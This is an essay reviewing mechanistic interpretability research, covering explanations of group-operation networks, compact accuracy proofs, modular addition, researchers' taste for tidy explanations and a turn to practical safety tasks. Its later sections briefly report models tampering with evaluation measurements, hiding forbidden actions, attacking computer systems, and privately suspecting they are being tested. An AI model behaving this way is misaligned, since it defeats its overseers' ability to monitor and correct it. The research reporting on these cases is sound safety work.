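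The main experiments used S₅, the 120 rearrangements of five objects. A network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and outputs a logit for each of the 120 possible answers. Each of its 128 neurons adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, then applies ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. The output weights turn the neurons' activations into logits. There are only 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers can test a network on all of them.

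### Matrices or cosets?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. A representation ρ gives every element of a group a matrix, such that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). For S₃, one can label the corners of an equilateral triangle with the three card positions, and each rearrangement then becomes a rotation or reflection of the triangle. On this account, the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), uses its neurons to multiply them, and gives each candidate answer z the logit

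tr(ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z⁻¹)),

where z⁻¹ undoes z, and the trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If z is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest trace.

Several kinds of evidence supported this. Two representations of S₅ accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The input weights spanned only 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, exactly as many as those two representations need. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices for xy from the neurons' activations, almost without error. When they removed the part of the activations that matched the main representation of xy, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing. Removing the parts that matched x or y alone did not raise the loss. They found similar patterns in networks trained on six other groups.

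*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same kind of network and concluded that it works differently. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the two rearrangements of three cards that leave the first card in place. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element of the group gives a coset. In this example, the cosets include the two rearrangements that move the first card to second place and the two that move it to third.

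Suppose a neuron has to detect whether card A, which starts first, also ends first. The rearrangement y moves A to position p, and x then moves the card at position q to the front, so A ends first only if p = q. The neuron can receive 2, 0 or −2 depending on p, and −2, 0 or 2 depending on q. The sum is zero exactly when A ends first. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to detect those. When either neuron is active, the output weights favour answers in which A is not first. With enough neurons like these, the network can rule out every wrong answer.

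Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. More than 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most of those hardly varied within a coset at all. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. They then tested predictions by intervening on the networks. If all that matters is whether a sum is zero, reversing the signs of both inputs to the neurons should preserve accuracy, while reversing only one should sharply reduce it. Accuracy was 100% when both were reversed and 0% when only one was.

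### Evidence that fits both

The logits can't settle the matter, as S₃ shows. For any x and y, the six candidate answers fall into three kinds:

| Candidate answer | How many | Trace | Cards in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| One swap away from it | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Every card misplaced | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The number of cards in the right place is always one more than the trace. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a network that counted cards would give the same outputs as one that multiplied matrices. The same relation holds for the main representation that Chughtai and colleagues found in S₅. Stander and colleagues proved a more general link between traces and shared cosets, and argued that weights organised by cosets will also concentrate on a few representations. The evidence from logits, weight directions and ablations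 therefore fits both accounts.

The teams disagreed about whether the network multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that it does, except for a representation whose matrices are single numbers, 1 or −1. They also pointed to observations that the matrix account does not predict, most importantly the coset pattern. Neurons associated with the same subgroup sometimes corresponded to different representations in different networks, although they behaved identically. Replacing ReLU with absolute value, which lets one neuron detect sums on both sides of zero, made the networks even more accurate.

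Neither account explained why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another of the same size.

Stander and colleagues said that their confidence came from the interventions. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) therefore repeated them on networks trained to add modulo 53, which means finding the remainder when a sum is divided by 53. (This is not the Wu who defended distributed alignment search.) Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only zero, so these networks cannot be using the coset algorithm.

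| Intervention | Accuracy, S₅ | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse one sign | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Use absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The interventions could have refuted the coset account, and every result was consistent with it. This is only weak evidence for the account, however, because networks that work differently also pass these tests.

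### A third account

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the two proposed mechanisms mutually inconsistent, although the observations behind them are compatible. Wu and colleagues concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but not how the neurons work together. The matrix account did not explain how the multiplication step works. The coset account allowed many possible weights, some of which would make a poor network, and it omitted a bias term in the output.

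Their own account centres on what they call a ρ-set, a set of vectors that a representation's matrices only rearrange. For S₃, the three corners of the triangle are a ρ-set, because every rotation or reflection moves corners to corners. The values 2, 0 and −2 in the card example can be the positions of those corners along a line. Wu and colleagues found that all the neurons in such a circuit use the same line, and that together they cover every pair of corners. If a is the direction of the line and b and b′ are corners, the circuit's logit for z is

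−Σ (b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′) × ReLU(a · (b − b′)),

summed over all pairs. When z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the identity and leaves every corner in place. Pairs with b = b′ then contribute nothing, and every other pair that contributes raises the logit, because different corners point away from each other. A wrong answer moves some b′ onto b, which lowers the logit.

A neuron of this kind has both properties that the earlier teams reported. Its weights are combinations of entries in a representation's matrices, and they are constant on each coset. The account also explains why networks learn one of the four-dimensional representations more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set for the more common representation has five vectors, so a full circuit needs 25 neurons. The smallest for the other has ten, so a full circuit needs 100 of the network's 128 neurons.

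### Turning an explanation into a proof

The new account could fit more observations and still be wrong, so Wu and colleagues tested it with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Running a small network on every input establishes its accuracy, but someone who understands the network should be able to prove that it is accurate with less computation. Researchers therefore turn the explanation into a program that calculates a lower bound on accuracy. They judge the explanation by how close the bound is to the true accuracy and how much computation the program saves. The bound must be valid even if the explanation is false, so a false explanation should lead to a bound well below the true accuracy rather than an invalid one.

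Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had a single attention head, which gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller whole number and copied what it attended to. Running a model on every possible input took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and the average accuracy was 99.92%. One proof used the network's structure to show that it was enough to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers. It needed about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3%. A proof that relied more heavily on the mechanistic explanation needed 2²¹ operations but guaranteed only 70.2%.

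Among the shorter proofs, bounds tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. But the bound also depends on how good the proof is. Removing one algebraic trick for handling sums lowered the guarantee from 70.2% to 34.9%, with the same explanation and about the same amount of computation.

### How the accounts fared

For the group networks, Wu and colleagues' program builds an idealised network that follows the ρ-set account exactly, then calculates the margin by which the right answer's logit exceeds the others. This margin is the same for every pair of inputs, because the idealised logits depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so one run is enough. The program then calculates an upper bound on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than that bound, the real network must give the right answer.

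They tried this on 100 networks trained on S₅. The proof took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. The average guaranteed accuracy was 50.4%, but the program guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half.

The researchers found that 45% of the networks departed from the account, either because the neurons did not share a single line or because some pairs of vectors were missing. For the other 55%, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Both of the older observations held in every network, so they had not revealed these differences. The account fitted fewer networks on other groups, with 52% for S₄ and 22% for A₅, a group of 60 rearrangements.

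A similar program based on cosets guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network, and Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful bound from the matrix account either. These results are weaker evidence against the older accounts than they seem, because a poor proof can give a low bound even when the explanation is good. Wu and colleagues also wrote the coset proof while proposing a rival account, and they acknowledge that some of the proof's worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. The high guarantees are stronger evidence for the ρ-set account, because a network can get one only if its weights are close to those the account describes.

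The saving of about two-thirds also leaves out the work of finding the ρ-sets. Wu and colleagues ran that search several times per network and kept the result with the best bound. Choosing the best result can't make a bound invalid, but with the searches included, the whole procedure did not necessarily take less computation than checking every input.

### Why proofs are hard to scale

Gross and colleagues compare a proof to an ablation that sets everything unexplained to its most damaging values. A proof covers every input in its scope, whereas an ordinary ablation test averages over sampled inputs. An explanation that merely restates the network also does poorly when used in a proof, because it saves no computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising partly because they assess accuracy and simplicity together, though Jaburi also worked on the group proofs.

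Assuming the worst makes accuracy guarantees much weaker as networks grow. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of four matrices in the attention calculation separately, the actual error was small. But the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way, which made the error bound orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up. One remedy they suggest is to settle for guarantees about typical behaviour.

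Another obstacle is that people have had to write a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct one automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the resulting bounds were informative for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Much of the difficulty comes from features that act on the same neuron, because the proof must account for their interactions. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders to let one feature dominate each neuron. In the middle layer, keeping only the dominant features preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without this training.

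*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents algorithms that find circuits guaranteed to agree with the model over a continuous range of inputs or replacement activations. This strengthens the usual test of a circuit's output, but it doesn't test researchers' claims about what the components do.

### Clocks and pizzas

Different explanations do not always conflict, because networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. Adding modulo 12 is like reading a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Neel Nanda and others had found a transformer that adds this way, by placing numbers around a circle and adding their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks instead take the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through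 the centre, so the network can find the answer from the "pizza" slice that contains the midpoint.

The two algorithms give a candidate answer c different logits:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs and w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is zero when a and b are opposite each other, and the midpoint then doesn't determine the correct slice. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One network was 32.8% accurate with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

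When Zhong and colleagues isolated the network's circles one at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits. The clock formula still explained about 75%, even though the network did not use the clock algorithm. Other networks did use it, and some used both algorithms at once.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each neuron narrows the answer to a set of numbers, and together the neurons narrow it to one. The sets are usually only approximate cosets, so the algorithm can work even when the modulus is prime. McCracken and colleagues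 found this pattern in networks of several designs and depths, and consider it consistent with Stander and colleagues' results.

Wu and colleagues reconciled two accounts by adding detail, whereas McCracken and colleagues did so by leaving detail out. Even if the common algorithm McCracken and colleagues describe is correct, the difference between clocks and pizzas still matters for predicting which sums a network is most likely to get wrong. Opposite numbers are a problem only if the network uses midpoints.

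## Do interpretability researchers prefer tidy explanations to accurate ones?

For the networks that combine rearrangements, the account with the best accuracy guarantees was more complicated than the two earlier accounts. Similarly, Redwood Research had to add several details to the textbook account of induction heads before it scored well. If researchers tend to stop at the tidy version, readers should trust tidy explanations somewhat less than they would based on the published tests alone.

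No published study seems to have measured whether interpretability researchers prefer tidy explanations to accurate ones. An experiment could show researchers pairs of explanations for compiled Tracr models, whose algorithms are known exactly, and count how often they choose a neat false explanation over an untidy true one. For now, the evidence comes from psychology experiments on other people, studies of data scientists, and the field's own publications.

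### Simple causes and the feeling of understanding

*Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) reports four experiments on how people choose between explanations. In a typical problem, an alien has two symptoms. Either one disease causes both, or the alien has two diseases that cause one symptom each. When people knew nothing about how common the diseases were, they generally chose the single disease.

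Preferring the simpler diagnosis is often sensible. If every disease affects 1 alien in 15 and the diseases are independent, the probability of having the single disease is 1/15, and the probability of having both of the others is only 1/225. But if each of the other two affects 4 aliens in 5, the probability of having both is 0.64, nearly ten times that of the single disease. Lombrozo found that people needed disproportionately strong probabilistic evidence before they gave up the simpler diagnosis. Those who chose a simple but improbable diagnosis also tended to overestimate how common the disease was. People could overcome the preference when the probabilities unambiguously favoured the complex diagnosis.

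People don't always prefer explanations with fewer causes, however. In *Evaluating Everyday Explanations*, Zemla, Sloman and colleagues (2017) asked people to judge the quality of real explanations collected from online forums and other sites. Simplicity did not predict the ratings, and people preferred explanations with more causal mechanisms. The researchers suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. A complex explanation such as the IOI circuit, with 26 heads in seven groups, might appeal to readers for this reason, because every part has a function and together the functions lead to the right name.

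In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing out step by step how some of them worked, people rated their understanding lower. Over twelve studies, this overconfidence, which the paper calls the "illusion of explanatory depth", was strongest for things with visible mechanisms and much weaker for facts, procedures and stories. A circuit diagram makes a network's parts visible in a similar way, though nobody has tested whether it produces the same illusion. However, researchers who test a circuit have to write down what each part does, and writing explanations reduced people's confidence in these studies.

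The philosopher J. D. Trout (2002) argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that the feeling of having understood something is a poor guide to truth. Trout attributes the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think after learning an outcome that one could have predicted it. Many false theories in the history of science gave people this feeling. Trout's argument draws on existing psychology and history and offers no new experimental evidence about scientists.

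Expertise may partly protect people from appealing but bad explanations. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) showed people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with irrelevant facts about the brain added. The irrelevant facts made explanations, especially bad ones, more satisfying to ordinary adults and to students taking a neuroscience course, but not to neuroscience experts. In interpretability, the researchers who correctly guessed how badly the textbook account of induction heads would score had not mistaken it for a complete explanation.

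These studies are good evidence that people can find a false explanation satisfying, but weak evidence about interpretability researchers. These researchers know more about their subject than the participants did about zips, and they can run experiments before accepting an explanation.

### People who use interpretability tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied people closer to the field. They observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197 others about two popular tools that show how much each input contributes to a model's prediction. Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and the researchers concluded that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them.

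In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied disagreements between such tools. The data scientists they interviewed said they often saw these disagreements and had no principled way to decide which explanation to believe. Many used informal rules instead.

This is fairly good evidence that technical training does not stop people from accepting explanations they haven't checked. But the participants used tools that other people had built, and those tools described how inputs related to predictions, not a network's internal parts. Neither study compared a tidy explanation with an accurate one. The data scientists may just have trusted a well-known tool.

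### Tasks, examples and reporting

Researchers often choose tasks because they are easy to study. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user mentions a harmful purpose. They chose the task for "its simplicity", since one added phrase triggers the behaviour and every answer is clearly right or wrong. On 129 questions, mentioning a harmful purpose reduced accuracy from 100% to 48.1%, and suppressing one feature associated with refusal raised it to 93%.

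Starting with simple tasks is reasonable, and Goel and colleagues also tested several rival explanations. But simple tasks probably have neater mechanisms than most of what a language model does. The IOI task is an extreme case, since it uses 15 sentence templates and the model almost always answers correctly. Even if researchers described every mechanism they studied accurately, the published explanations would make networks look tidier than they are.

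Selecting examples has a similar effect. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they drew their case studies from these successes. According to the research digest *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights july 25*, attribution graphs have since worked in several models but still explain only a minority of prompts. Readers of the 2025 paper can allow for the selection because it gives the success rate, but that rate depends on when the researchers felt they had learned something, and Trout distrusts that feeling.

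Reporting habits also leave room for bias. Work by Mahale and by Miller and colleagues showed that researchers can find and test a circuit in many defensible ways, and that the choice affects the conclusion. A researcher could try several settings and publish the neatest result without breaking any rule. This gives researchers an opportunity to favour tidy explanations, but it isn't evidence that they do so.

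There is also evidence against such a preference. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a song that mocks some of the field's methods, says that interpretability researchers worry about their methods more than researchers in any other area of AI. That is one person's impression, but much of the published record fits it. Variengien helped find the IOI circuit and later published a much lower score for it. Nanda co-authored both an influential explanation of the group networks and the paper on illusory directions in MLPs. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a post in which Google DeepMind's team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders and gave that research lower priority. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites several recent calls for the field to make claims that others can falsify and reproduce.

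The field's habits are therefore good evidence that tidy explanations are over-represented in published research. They are much weaker evidence that researchers prefer tidy explanations to accurate ones, because researchers would produce the same pattern if they only needed to start with manageable problems.

### Why few people used causal scrubbing

In a retrospective review posted under Redwood Research's article on causal scrubbing, Buck Shlegeris gives three reasons why few researchers built on the method. First, it is moderately annoying to implement. Second, it "makes your explanations look bad", so researchers have little incentive to get it working. Third, the field does not put much effort into checking whether its explanations are faithful, and Redwood Research failed to convince many people that a low score meant an explanation was importantly unfaithful.

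Shlegeris thinks the explanations look bad because they are unimpressive, and that nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of anything beyond a toy model. Shlegeris also doubts that anyone will. According to the review, the method's main contribution was its negative results, because they persuaded the team to give up interpretability research a few months later. Shlegeris wishes the team had never started it.

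Shlegeris helped develop the method and so has a reason to blame its poor reception on other people's incentives. But the criticism also applies to the IOI paper, which Shlegeris co-authored.

A commenter replying in the same thread agrees that consistently low scores partly explain the method's limited use, but points out that it has had some success on toy models. The commenter had written a version by hand to check published explanations of small networks, and found that the explanations for modular arithmetic held up quite well. Two other researchers used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles.

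These successes show that causal scrubbing does not give every explanation a low score. If it gave even correct explanations low scores, its low scores for explanations of language models would be weak evidence against them. They might still be weak evidence if the unusual combinations of activations that the method creates do more damage in larger models. Another commenter worried that the method is too strict about what counts as a circuit.

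If researchers avoid a test because it gives embarrassing results, that would be close to preferring tidy explanations, but not if they avoid it because it is slow or because nobody knows what a score of 50% means. Neither Shlegeris's review nor the small number of follow-up papers is enough to tell these motives apart.

### When is simplicity evidence?

A preference for simple explanations is not necessarily a bias. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanatory virtues, which make an explanation more likely to be true, from explanatory values, which are whatever researchers look for in practice. They list simplicity among the virtues that current methods often neglect, along with explaining many observations together and appealing to general laws.

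Their framework combines four accounts of what makes an explanation good:

- **Bayesian:** The explanation makes the observed data probable (accuracy), makes specific predictions (precision), and was plausible beforehand, given background knowledge (its prior).
- **Kuhnian**, after the historian of science Thomas Kuhn: It is accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful. A fruitful explanation also predicts observations that were not available when someone proposed it.
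- **Deutschian**, after the physicist David Deutsch: It is falsifiable and hard to vary, which means that nobody can easily adjust it to fit inconvenient results.
- **Nomological**, after the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim: It appeals to general laws instead of coincidences.

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important criteria for choosing between explanations that are already valid. They then judge four methods by these criteria.

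| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (sorting inputs or activations into groups and describing each group) | Testable, and researchers can control the number of groups | Gives no causal mechanism, and unusual inputs may not fit |
| Sparse autoencoders | Testable on new data, with one set of features for many activations | Easy to vary, because researchers can add features, and some features hardly affect the output |
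| Circuits | Causal, and testable by intervention | Researchers usually explain one task at a time and seldom derive general laws |
| Compact proofs | Reward accuracy and simplicity together | Judge explanations that other methods produce, and do not yet work for much larger models |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi reached the verdicts by their own judgement, using a three-level scale, and Jaburi has worked on compact proofs. The claim that the virtues indicate truth also rests on arguments from the philosophy of science. They did not check whether explanations with more of these virtues are more often right about networks whose mechanisms are known.

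"Simple" can mean several things too. Parsimony counts the entities in an explanation, conciseness measures the length of its description in bits, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that can generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes an activation with one feature from a dictionary of about a million, and another uses two features from a dictionary of 256. The first description is more parsimonious, but the second is more concise if we ignore the strengths of the features, because naming two items out of 256 takes 16 bits and naming one out of a million takes about 20. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging sparse autoencoders by description length instead of the number of active features gave researchers a principled way to choose the size of the dictionary and prevented unwanted splitting of one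 feature into several.

Their definition of "hard to vary" shows how simplicity and accuracy can be traded against each other. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − (complexity of E).

Suppose someone extends the three-step explanation of the IOI task with a clause about the object being given, to account for some of the model's mistakes. If the clause takes 20 bits to state and improves the fit by an average of 0.1 bits per sentence, it gains only 10 bits over 100 sentences and isn't worth adding. Over 1,000 sentences it gains 100 bits, and the more complicated explanation is better. So simplicity is a reason to be cautious about adding detail when data are scarce, but enough data can outweigh it.

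The formula also shows that treating simplicity as evidence requires a strong assumption about networks, one that needs justification. With complexity in bits, maximising hv is the same as applying Bayes' theorem with a prior probability proportional to 2^(−complexity). An explanation that is 10 bits shorter than its rival then starts out about 1,000 times as probable.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) offer one justification for favouring short explanations in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A network that performs well on new data must have learned some of the regularities in its training data, and a short description can capture a regularity. They also conjecture that people can understand the algorithms such networks learn, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without this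 principle. That may be so, but it's no reason to think the principle is true. They acknowledge that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb. A short explanation of such a network would probably be wrong.

The other justification for preferring simple explanations is that complicated ones are more likely to fit accidents of the data. Anani and colleagues' certified IOI circuit supports this, since it was smaller than the ordinary circuit but did better on unfamiliar prompts. For induction heads, however, the extra details made the explanation fit better. So researchers have to compare the simple and complicated versions on inputs that weren't used to construct either.

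A description can also be short because human language already has a word for the concept it uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define conciseness relative to background knowledge, and people already know what a name is. "Lowers the logits of names" is therefore a concise description of head 10.7, but the head turned out to suppress repeated tokens of all kinds. Shorter descriptions can also be harder to understand, as a zip file is harder to read than the original document. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore count a compression as an explanation only if it aids understanding. This requirement is sensible for explanations that people will use, but being easy to understand makes an explanation more likely to be true only if the network's computation is also easy to understand.

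### Judging explanations by their usefulness

If researchers can't rely on their sense of understanding, they can ask whether an explanation helps them do something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat usefulness on practical tasks as one form of fruitfulness. Shlegeris goes further and recommends that people who work with models' internals judge their techniques by such tasks instead of by measures of faithfulness. One such task is detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements that people use to judge its work.

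A comment from Redwood Research's team in the same thread suggests combining the two kinds of measure. Developers train language models to predict text but judge them largely by whether they write well. Similarly, researchers could use causal scrubbing to search for explanations and a practical task to judge whether the search succeeded.

Some of the largest interpretability teams have since moved in this direction. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", and now tries to solve problems that matter directly for AI safety. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described measuring progress with proxy tasks, which stand in for harder problems and which researchers can test on today's models.

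*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team used to aim mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. Over the past year it has concentrated more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that the team needs to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Both reasons concern urgency, so the change doesn't imply that Anthropic's earlier explanations were wrong.

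Practical tasks let researchers compare an interpretability method with something simpler. They also produce results that don't depend on how appealing a neuron's label is, such as how many harmful texts the neuron detects. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether single neurons are useful for safety work. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

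The same result is weaker evidence that the label is right. A neuron could detect harmful text because it responds to angry language, which is common in such text. It would still be a useful detector on similar data, but the label "detects harm" would be wrong, and the neuron would miss a politely worded request for a weapon. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting system is a more extreme case of a useful explanation that is not faithful.

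Usefulness is better evidence of truth when someone can check the answer independently. The digest *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june* describes a method in which one model turns activations into text and another tries to reconstruct the activations from that text. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the texts helped researchers trace unexpected replies in Russian to badly formatted training data, and the researchers could inspect that data directly. The method also indicated that the model suspected it was being tested. This signal exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% on ordinary conversations, and in seven of the ten the model had written nothing about being tested. Nobody can directly check whether the model had this suspicion. The signal did change as expected when researchers made the tests more realistic or steered the model's awareness, but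 this is less direct support than finding the faulty data.

A correct explanation can also fail on a practical task. For example, a correct account of how GPT-2 small chooses between "Mary" and "John" might not help anyone detect a deceptive model. Success on a proxy task may not carry over to the harder problem it stands for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this issue "proxy fidelity" and lists it as an open problem. Researchers who try many tools on one proxy task and keep the best will also overestimate how well that tool works, just as they would if they chose it by its faithfulness score.

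Some practical uses of interpretability need a faithful explanation. Lindsey writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A tool that usually helps auditors find problems can still give the wrong reason for a particular action, and developers who rely on that reason may change the wrong part of the model's training.
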